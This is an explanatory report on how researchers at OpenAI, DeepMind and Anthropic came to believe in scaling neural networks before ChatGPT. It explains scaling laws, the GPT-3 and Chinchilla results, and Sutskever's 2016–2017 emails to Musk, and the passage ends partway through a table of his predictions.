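# AI laboratory insiders who were convinced by scaling before ChatGPT, and why the public heard so late

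## Who were the insiders, and which change of view is in question?

Between about 2017 and 2022, some researchers and executives at three artificial intelligence companies, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, came to believe that neural networks would keep gaining general ability as long as developers made them larger and trained them with more computing power. Most people outside the field encountered this idea only after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about five years after the earliest believers were convinced. "Insider" here means a researcher or leader at one of the three companies who had access to unpublished results before ChatGPT, including those who doubted the idea.

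### Language models, compute and loss

A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. In training, the network receives a passage from a large collection of text, the training data, and guesses the next token. An algorithm compares the guess with the actual next token, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. This happens billions of times. The network learns rules of grammar and facts about, say, France to the extent that they improve its guesses, without anyone writing them in.

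The guess is a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a large amount of text, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 on that token. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. In the OpenAI study *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on some 20 million web documents, about 16 billion words, that well-rated Reddit posts linked to. They estimated that training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. On that estimate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads 23 billion tokens once needs about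 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or two and a half days on a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced later that year, had 175 billion parameters and would have taken the same machine 3,640 days.

Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, data and compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as any of these grows. In the OpenAI study, for example, each doubling of the parameters reduced the loss by about 5 per cent.

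### The three companies and their people

DeepMind is the oldest of the three. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 in what was then "a very unfashionable area", as Hassabis (2019) recounted in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*. Google bought the London company in 2014, its largest European acquisition up to then, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's biography *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*. Hassabis ran it until he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Legg, the chief scientist, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008. Nando de Freitas, a machine learning researcher, came to DeepMind from a professorship at Oxford. The company made its name with systems that learn to play games, above all AlphaGo, which beat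 the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. When Hassabis looked back over 2019, he picked out protein structures, StarCraft II and a program that masters chess and Atari games without knowing the rules, but mentioned no language model.

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company with a billion dollars in pledges. Its research director was Ilya Sutskever, already one of the best-known figures in machine learning. He later became chief scientist and now runs his own company, Safe Superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist*. Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer at the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-chaired the board, and Altman later became chief executive. Dario Amodei joined in 2016 and rose to vice president of research. When he left, OpenAI (2020)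 credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction together with Sutskever.

Anthropic grew out of that departure. OpenAI announced on 29 December 2020 that Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project. Anthropic registered in California on 3 February 2021, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. In May Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, with Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. The co-founders included Jared Kaplan of Johns Hopkins University, who had led the scaling study at OpenAI with Sam McCandlish; Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who had directed policy at OpenAI; and Benjamin Mann, who had been a member of OpenAI's technical staff.

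Five of the ten people who wrote the scaling study of January 2020 were at Anthropic a year and a half later. Before 2021, Anthropic's founders formed their views as OpenAI employees looking at OpenAI's results, often in the same meetings as Sutskever and Altman. Their testimony and OpenAI's therefore don't describe two independent discoveries. The testimony of DeepMind's people comes closer to an outside check, because they worked in another city on other kinds of system.

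### Three beliefs that pass for one

To say that somebody "believed in scaling" can mean any of three things.

The most modest claim, which this report calls the loss claim, is that loss falls predictably with scale. It rests on measurements and the assumption that the measured trend will continue, and anyone with enough computers can test it. Kaplan and colleagues found no sign of a departure from the trend at the largest sizes they tried, though they added that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

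The ability claim is that, as the loss falls, the model acquires useful general abilities for which nobody specifically trained it. This does not follow from the loss claim, because loss is an average over every token in the text, and a small drop could reflect better reasoning or only better prediction of commas. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who worked at none of the three companies, set out one argument for the connection in a long 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. In Branwen's account, a network early in training lowers its loss on arithmetic by memorising sums, but the internet contains far more sums than the network can store. Past a certain point, the most efficient way to predict the digits after an equals sign is to do the addition, so further training favours whatever part of the network does that. Branwen thought the same pressure applied to other skills, including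 learning a new task from a few examples. Kaplan and colleagues had offered a milder reason to care about text, which was that people can express most reasoning tasks in it.

The weak point of the ability claim is that a loss curve doesn't show when particular abilities will appear, as Branwen conceded. He set aside the question of what each further drop in loss would make possible in the real world, and he remarked that nobody would have expected GPT-3's writing from its scores on the standard tests. If he was right, much of the evidence for the claim came from experimenting with a large model, which insiders could do earlier and more freely than anyone else.

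The AGI claim is that artificial general intelligence is near and dangerous. OpenAI's Charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This claim also has two parts, and a person may accept only one. OpenAI's founding announcement expressed a belief only in the danger. It said that human-level AI could damage society on a scale that was hard to imagine, but also that "it's hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach". OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which Sutskever wrote with his colleague Jan Leike to announce a team for controlling AI systems much more capable than people, expresses both beliefs. It says that superintelligence, a level well beyond AGI, "could arrive this decade" and could lead to human extinction, though a footnote acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about the speed of development.

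The scaling hypothesis falls between the ability claim and the AGI claim. It is the idea that scaling simple methods will yield general intelligence, or most of it. To predict when that will happen, someone who accepts the hypothesis still needs a view about how fast compute will grow and who will pay for it. Whether such a system would be dangerous is a separate question, which depends on whether people could control it.

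A study from Baidu, the Chinese search company, shows that the loss claim can be made on its own. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) took the best available models for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into subsets, each about twice the size of the last, and looked for the model that did best on each one. The work took roughly fifty years of processor time. In all four fields the error fell along a regular curve, with every doubling of the data removing a constant proportion of it. That proportion works out at between 5 and 22 per cent over the range of slopes they report. Better model designs shifted the curve down without making it steeper.

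This was the loss claim, made publicly two years before OpenAI's version. In their introduction, Hestness and colleagues proposed using it to find faults in models, set accuracy targets, decide whether to collect more data and plan computer systems. They wrote about improving products, and they expected each curve to end in a floor of error that no amount of data would remove. An engineer could accept every number in the study and still expect only better products, such as a more accurate dictation service. They also cited earlier work, with Dario Amodei as first author, on a speech recognition system whose error had fallen in the same regular way as its training data grew. Amodei had therefore seen much the same kind of curve as the Baidu group, but we can't tell from the curve what he concluded from it.

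Baidu published the loss claim, with formulas, in December 2017, and OpenAI did so in January 2020. So if insiders held something back from the public, or failed to get it across, it was more likely the ability claim or the AGI claim.

### What counts as evidence of a past belief

A private update is a change of belief that appears in internal documents, decisions or closed conversations, and a public update is the same change stated openly where people outside the field could hear it. A historian can use four kinds of material to date either one, and they are not equally good.

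The best source is a dated private document. Someone who wrote an email or a planning memo in 2018 did not know how things would turn out, and had less reason than a public speaker to perform for an audience. These documents can still mislead, because a founder writing to a wealthy backer is trying to persuade, and one side or the other has usually chosen which emails come out in a lawsuit.

Decisions that required a sacrifice, such as giving up a senior job or spending most of a budget on computers, are the next kind of evidence, and they are stronger evidence of belief than talk. The founding of Anthropic shows both the strength and the limits of this evidence. Amodei left a vice presidency at OpenAI, a leading laboratory, colleagues followed him within weeks, and the new company raised $124 million for what it described as "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems".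 People who expected large models to stop improving would hardly have done that. But the decision fits the ability claim about as well as the AGI claim, and people also leave companies because they disagree with how they are run. OpenAI said in December 2020 that the group would probably concentrate "less on product development and more on research". Such decisions show that people held a belief strongly enough to act on it, but identifying the belief requires going back to the documents.

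Public statements made at the time have dates just as firm, and anyone can check them, but they were written for an audience. A laboratory's announcement has to attract recruits and reassure investors without alarming regulators or inviting mockery. These aims conflict, so a statement may understate or greatly overstate what its author thought. OpenAI's remark in 2015 that the timing of human-level AI was hard to predict may have been its founders' honest opinion, but it was also the prudent thing for a new non-profit to publish. Only private material from the same months could show whether the founders believed it.

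Recollections given years later rank last as evidence, and the story of the early believers relies heavily on them. The speaker already knows that ChatGPT succeeded. People tend to remember a slow, doubtful change of mind as a single moment of insight, and a reputation for foresight is worth money in an industry that competes for staff and capital. Recollections are still useful because often no other record of a conversation exists. They deserve more trust when the speaker admits to having been wrong, since the incentive is to claim foresight, and still more when an older document supports them.

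The dates below fix the order of events from OpenAI's first GPT model to the Superalignment announcement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2018 | OpenAI publishes GPT-1 |
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases a small version |
| 5 November 2019 | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 |
| 23 January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws |
| 28 May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
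| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI announces paid access to its models for software developers |
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces Dario Amodei's departure |
| 28 May 2021 | Anthropic announces its $124 million funding round |
| 29 March 2022 | DeepMind publishes its study of the language model Chinchilla |
| 12 May 2022 | DeepMind publishes Gato, a single network for many tasks |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
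| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces Superalignment |

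## What did the scaling results of 2020 to 2022 show?

Most of the technical evidence behind the insiders' beliefs is in four papers that they published between January 2020 and March 2022, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever and Jack Clark knew of the earliest paper, on scaling laws, before it came out, since Kaplan and colleagues thanked them in it for discussions and comments on drafts.

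### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues studied what determines a language model's loss. They mostly trained transformers, the type of network that GPT-2 and GPT-3 use, and changed one property at a time. They varied the number of parameters across six orders of magnitude, the amount of training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and the network's shape, for example by making it shallower and wider while holding the number of parameters constant. Shape had very little effect on the loss. A network with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

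Scale mattered a great deal. To measure the effect of parameters, the group trained models of many sizes on the whole dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling. For data, they trained one large model on subsets of the text and ended each run when the loss on unseen text no longer improved. For compute, they worked out which model size reached the lowest loss on each budget. A power law fitted each set of results:

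- L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050, where C is compute, divided in the best way between parameters and tokens

The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ depend on how a program splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents set the rate of improvement. Each law holds only while the other quantities are plentiful. On a fixed dataset, for instance, adding parameters eventually stops helping.

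Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11 per cent, so a thousand times the compute cuts the original loss by 29 per cent.

| Quantity increased | Exponent | Cut in loss from doubling | Cut from ten times as much | Cut from a thousand times as much |
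|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% | 41% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% | 48% |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% | 29% |

Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that a power law means diminishing returns, and on these figures alone, the gains from scaling look too small to justify the compute.

### Why a small, steady fall impressed people

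Because loss is a logarithm, improvements look smaller than they are. A model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the correct token a probability of 5 per cent. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the loss would be 2.12 and the typical probability 12 per cent. Loss also has a floor above zero, because no reader can know exactly how a sentence will continue. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from this floor might be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in that distance could bring a large gain in quality. Their rough guess for the floor was 1.7. If so, the same thousandfold increase would remove two thirds of the removable loss.

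The trend was also regular, holding over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The models had trained only on web pages linked from Reddit, yet their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel. Because the shape of the network hardly mattered, further progress did not seem to need a new invention.

That regularity had commercial value. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explained why from Anthropic's point of view. The cost and outcome of a research project are normally both uncertain. With a scaling law, a developer can train a series of small models, fit a line to their losses and estimate how well a large model will perform before paying for it. Scaling laws therefore "de-risk" the investment, in the paper's phrase. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Benjamin Mann were among its authors, so this is insiders' own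 account of why the curves mattered, though the argument also suited Anthropic, which needed investors.

Kaplan and colleagues warned that they had no theory of why the scaling laws held, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. Their equations also contradicted each other at large scale. Their recommended training recipe added new text so slowly that the compute law eventually predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two predictions crossed at about a trillion parameters and less than three times the compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI described four months later. Kaplan and colleagues expected the laws to fail at or before that point, but its location was uncertain by a factor of ten either way, so GPT-3's builders could not rule out that the trend would end with that model.

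### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3), each on 300 billion tokens. Loss continued to follow the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight deviation.

The paper mainly examined whether a lower loss brought new abilities. At the time, developers usually adapted a language model to each task by fine-tuning it, which means changing its parameters by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and put the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues. To get the model to correct grammar, they wrote a few faulty sentences, each followed by a corrected version, and then one more faulty sentence. The most likely continuation was a correction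 of that last sentence. They called this few-shot learning. They typically gave the model 10 to 100 examples, but also tested it with one example or only an instruction.

GPT-2 had been poor at working from a prompt. It correctly answered 4 per cent of the factual questions in the Natural Questions test, whereas GPT-3 answered 29.9 per cent when its prompt included examples. On TriviaQA, another general-knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 71.2 per cent without looking anything up. The best earlier system scored 68.0 per cent, although it had been fine-tuned and could search an index of 21 million documents.

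In a third test, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which is hard to do without following the whole passage. Other researchers had recently used the test to argue that scaling was bringing diminishing returns, because doubling the size of a model had added only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 scored 86.4 per cent, against a previous best of 68.0.

The arithmetic results are the most telling because they help show whether GPT-3 was only repeating its training text. The model solved 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the test problems and found 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests the model was calculating. This fits the argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that a network eventually does better by learning addition than by memorising sums, though Branwen wrote the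 essay after seeing GPT-3, so it was not a prediction.

People found it hard to tell GPT-3's news articles from those written by humans. For each model tested, about 80 Americans read articles of about 200 words and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right 86 per cent of the time about a deliberately bad model and 52 per cent of the time about GPT-3, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

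GPT-3 also failed clearly at some tasks. It scored 49.4 per cent, no better than chance, when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It could almost never restore a word spelled backwards, perhaps because it reads fragments of words rather than letters. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and over long passages it repeated and contradicted itself. A bug had also left some test questions in the training text, and OpenAI could not afford to train the model again, so Brown and colleagues rescored the tests using only questions that did not overlap with the training text. In most cases the results barely changed.

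Specialists' reactions varied. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected further gains from much larger models. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* also called the behaviour surprising and noted that GPT-2 mostly lacked it. Branwen, by contrast, recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the paper met with "much scoffing" at the cost of such modest gains.

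### Chinchilla and the balance between parameters and data

OpenAI had built GPT-3 on advice that proved wrong about how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens only as compute to the power 0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five and a half times larger and give it less than twice the text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Other laboratories followed this advice, and by early 2022 they had built models of up to 530 billion parameters but still trained them on about 300 billion tokens.

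At DeepMind, where researchers disagreed about how far language models could go, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured the balance again. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division of a budget by three methods:

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
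2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the number of parameters within each. The loss traced a valley, too high when the model was either too small or too large for the budget, and the bottom of the valley gave the best size.
3. They fitted all the final losses with one formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Here E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text.

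The exponents were between 0.46 and 0.50 for parameters and between 0.50 and 0.54 for tokens. Parameters and data should therefore grow about equally, each roughly tripling when compute increases tenfold.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, whatever the amount of text. Partway through a long schedule the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than if the schedule had been designed to end there. This made short runs look less effective than they were and distorted the estimated balance between model size and amount of text. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann's group saw the trend bend slightly at larger sizes.

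Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their conclusion on a full-sized model. DeepMind's largest language model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the new analysis, the best model for the same compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team built one with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0 and GPT-3's 43.9. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four. In 2021 a panel of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4 per cent in June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that figure fifteen months early. The comparison is good evidence but rests on only two large training runs. Chinchilla also used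 a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. It was trained on more text, so its training data was more likely to include test passages. For that reason Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of text prediction than on exams such as MMLU.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the result as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, and adds that developers now often exceed this ratio on purpose to get a small model that is cheap to run. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of its size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what it got. GPT-3 had been the strongest public evidence for scaling, yet it used its compute wastefully, and a better model could have been trained for the same money. The correction also weakened the reason for expecting a breakdown near a trillion parameters,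 since that forecast depended on adding text slowly. But it raised a new worry about where to find trillions of tokens of good text.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Developers could not tell from these results what the next model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues had raised the problem in 2020 by comparing it to economics, where steady growth of the whole economy does not reveal which inventions lie behind it. Two years later, Ganguli and colleagues made it the subject of their paper and compared it to the weather. A seasonal average is easier to forecast than the temperature on a given day, because single days vary much more. Any one task makes up a tiny part of the text that the loss averages over, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average hardly moves.

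Some abilities improved abruptly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent right. Smaller versions of Gopher scored under 30 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25 per cent, and the full model scored 60 per cent. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, a hundredfold increase in size brought very little improvement, but the next doubling raised the share of correct programs from 6 to 13 per cent.

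Some of this abruptness probably comes from marking answers only as right or wrong. If a sum has a three-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently, raising its accuracy per digit from 20 to 43 to 93 per cent raises the share of wholly correct answers from 0.8 to 8 to 80 per cent, much like GPT-3's scores. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related gap, which is that loss depends on the probability of the correct token but not on whether a wrong token is more probable. When a model always outputs its most probable token, its answer can change from wrong to right as the correct token becomes slightly more probable than a wrong one, even though the loss barely changes. A researcher who chose the right measure in advance might therefore see an ability coming, but would need to know which ability to look for.

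Ganguli and colleagues thought that developers often would not know what their models could do. To show this, they gave Anthropic's language models short descriptions of criminal defendants from Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. They considered this an improper use of such models and chose it as a warning. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, and nobody had built it for this task. It was right 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent of a commercial tool that produces risk scores for defendants, and its errors showed a similar racial bias. They added that many of the most surprising abilities appeared only in large models, so experiments on small ones would miss them. In early 2022 the largest language model that anyone could download for free had 20 billion parameters, while companies had models at least ten times that size.

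### Which belief the results supported

The claim about loss had the strongest support. OpenAI had extended the trend to a hundred times more compute, and a rival laboratory had remeasured it, corrected the recipe and used the corrected version to build a better model. Researchers still treat the laws as a reliable practical guide but are only beginning to explain them. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers what it calls the first theory to predict the exponents for real text when data is the limiting factor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports such laws even with artificial data that lacks the power-law patterns researchers often suggest as their source. The laws have proved less closely tied to performance on particular tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu,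 Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some tasks improve with scale while others level off or get worse.

The results supported the ability claim well on average but gave it little support in detail. By May 2020, a single network, GPT-3, had learned to add, answer trivia questions and imitate news articles without being trained for any of these tasks, so it was hard to maintain that a lower loss meant only better prediction of small details such as commas. Sceptics could still dispute what these abilities amounted to. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, predicted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but that those models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. The published scores could not settle the dispute because they did not show how well abilities like three-digit addition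 predicted harder kinds of reasoning.

The papers offered almost no direct evidence for the AGI claim. No one had shown what level of loss would correspond to AGI, so the curves could not predict when it would arrive, and they had no bearing on whether people could control such a system. OpenAI's own researchers expressed doubt in print. The GPT-3 paper, whose authors included Sutskever, Dario Amodei, Kaplan and Clark, warned that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and that some other method would probably have to supplement it. Brown and colleagues noted that the training objective gives every token equal weight, that a useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as predict text, and that a model which knows only text lacks experience of the physical world. They suggested learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adding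 images. The paper had thirty-one authors, so the passage may be a compromise, but it is still a reason not to assume that everyone who worked on GPT-3 thought in May 2020 that scaling alone would produce general intelligence. Someone could accept all these doubts and still expect AGI soon, if they believed that scaling would provide most of the necessary abilities and that the rest would be easy to add, but this was a judgement about future research that the loss curves could not confirm.

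## When did OpenAI's leaders decide that computing power was the key?

OpenAI's leaders decided that computing power was the key before they had a scaling law for language. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that large clusters of computers mattered less. By June 2017 he was crediting 95 per cent of progress to running big experiments quickly, and a month later he put the hardware cost of AGI at under $10 billion. The leaders therefore changed their minds privately between February 2016 and June 2017, and most of the evidence points to the first half of 2017.

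### Where the emails come from

The emails are public because of a lawsuit. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and later sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its non-profit mission. OpenAI (2024) published the three Sutskever emails, partly redacted, in a post headed *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, to show that it had needed billions of dollars for compute and that Musk had agreed to a for-profit company. Musk's lawyers also selected the documents they filed. GeekWire, whose reporter went through more than 200 documents from the case, described the latest batch as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

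Both parties chose what to disclose, but their opposing interests make the record slightly less likely to be one-sided. An email from mid-2017 in which Sutskever or Brockman doubted the need for so much compute would have damaged OpenAI's defence, so Musk's side had a reason to produce it. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes no such email among the exhibits released by the end of April 2026.

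The emails and sworn testimony are useful evidence, but no court has made findings about what OpenAI's founders believed in 2017. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not decide the merits, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and Bloomberg Law described the core claims as untested.

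### From February 2016 to June 2017

On 19 February 2016, Sutskever replied to an email in which Musk had said he was surprised the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts". Sutskever answered that concepts were only one of several problems. Researchers also had to get systems to learn without labelled examples, apply what they had learned to new tasks, and keep learning throughout their lives. Existing systems, he wrote, were "doing pretty badly with language". Computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell". He wrote that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive clusters, though well worth having, "play a less important role".

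That was a reasonable view at the time, because a large cluster could not speed up a single experiment much. Each adjustment in training starts from the result of the one before, so a second machine cannot simply run the second half of the training. Laboratories with many machines used them to run many experiments side by side. Sutskever told Musk on 12 June 2017 that this was no great advantage, and that this was why an academic laboratory had been able to compete with Google.

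By then engineers had learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks. Each chip processes different examples, and the system combines the results into one adjustment to the network. Facebook had just shown that the training speed of an image classifier rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 256. Sutskever estimated that a cluster could now run an experiment a hundred times bigger than a single machine could in about the same time. The smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months.

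OpenAI had also seen the effect in its own work on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. Its researchers began with a simpler one-against-one version. Their program learned by playing against itself and receiving rewards, a method that suits large clusters because thousands of processors can run separate games at once. In June each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, and Sutskever reported that adding more improved the results. The five-against-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger.

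Brockman gave the jury a more dramatic version. He said that the researcher Jakub Pachocki had trained the first bot on 16 cores, and that every week the team doubled the cores and the bot became twice as good, according to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2*. He was recalling events from nine years earlier, as a defendant whose case depended on OpenAI's need for compute, and it is unclear what "twice as good" would mean in a video game. But the June email supports his main point. Six doublings take 16 cores to about 1,000, and seven more give roughly the 128,000 cores on which OpenAI later trained its five-player team, according to PC Gamer, which cited OpenAI.

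According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, Brockman testified that "2017 was when we realized that's the resource we most needed to grow." OpenAI's timeline dates the realisation to "early 2017". The earliest supporting document it offers is the June email, so the realisation may have come some months before anyone put it in writing to Musk.

### The argument of 12 July 2017

A month later Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman the case for spending much more. It runs roughly as follows.

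1. People assume AI is hard because clever researchers have failed at it for decades. But neural networks, one of the earliest and simplest ideas in the field, turned out to be right, and only needed modern hardware. Slow computers may explain all the past failures.
2. Breakthroughs come from models that take seven to ten days to train. If a run takes longer, researchers cannot keep the details in their heads and improve on it. If it takes less time, they choose a bigger model. The speed of the hardware therefore limits which breakthroughs are within reach.
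3. Hardware for neural networks should become ten times faster each year for four or five years, as manufacturers build chips that perform a network's calculations in parallel.
4. Several key ideas are still missing. But once researchers can run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found".
5. In as little as four years, a single overnight run could use so much compute that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm would take two to four years of further experiments.
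6. OpenAI should therefore go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. It would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially after that, but could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

Sutskever compared the computer to a particle accelerator. Physics takes more than building bigger accelerators, but physicists whose accelerator is too small can't discover how the universe works, however clever they are.

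He listed many missing ideas. Nobody knew how to make a system use its understanding of one thing to learn another, for example to go from counting to multiplication to word problems. Nobody knew how to make systems curious, get them to discover underlying causes as a scientist does, or prepare them for situations unlike their training. He had already mentioned the first of these problems in his 2016 email. At that time he expected exceptional people to find the missing ideas, but by 2017 he expected that anyone competent could find them by running large enough experiments. This view is weaker than the scaling hypothesis because it still assumes that ideas are missing.

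The fourth step is the most doubtful. Sutskever was generalising from about five years in which researchers had solved problems as hardware improved. Those were the problems for which the available hardware was enough, so we can't infer from them how many others need far more compute than anyone can buy, or an idea that no experiment would suggest.

He was also writing to ask OpenAI's main donor for money, and he compared OpenAI's 600 GPUs with an estimated 100,000 at Google Brain, Google's AI research group. He had reason to exaggerate, but he and Brockman took the same position in other settings. In August they told Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, that they wanted to raise well over $100 million initially, because the data centre alone might cost that much. Brockman had already proposed making OpenAI a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018.

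The for-profit plan is weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders believed in computing power than it looks, because it could also have made them rich. Musk's lawyers read the jury a journal entry from August 2017 in which Brockman noted that the change might bring him a billion dollars. Musk came to think even Sutskever's figures were too low, and in December 2018 he told Altman that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

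### A route through games

Sutskever expected AGI to come from competition between programs. In the June email, under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI", he argued that when programs of similar skill compete, the challenge grows as they improve. He thought this could make them more intelligent "without bound". He also thought self-play offered "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can reward immensely complex strategies, and nobody has to collect any data. The July email describes researchers finding the final algorithm by experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation".

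Sutskever hardly mentions language in the parts of the two 2017 emails that OpenAI left readable. In the June update, he mentions programs that were learning to develop a language among themselves, which he called work in progress. He never proposes training a large network to predict human text. OpenAI published GPT-1 eleven months after the July email. Its leaders had settled on compute before they knew what to use it for, so the emails aren't evidence that they foresaw ChatGPT.

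### How the predictions turned out

The July email is unusually easy to check because Sutskever attached dates to much of it. Most of the deadlines fell in July 2020.

| Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Wrong, and still not true in 2026 |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Late by five years or more; AI systems began settling long-open problems in the mid-2020s |
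| AIs consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 | About five years late; DeepMind's AlphaCode performed like an average competitor in 2022, and an OpenAI system solved every problem set at the 2025 university world finals |
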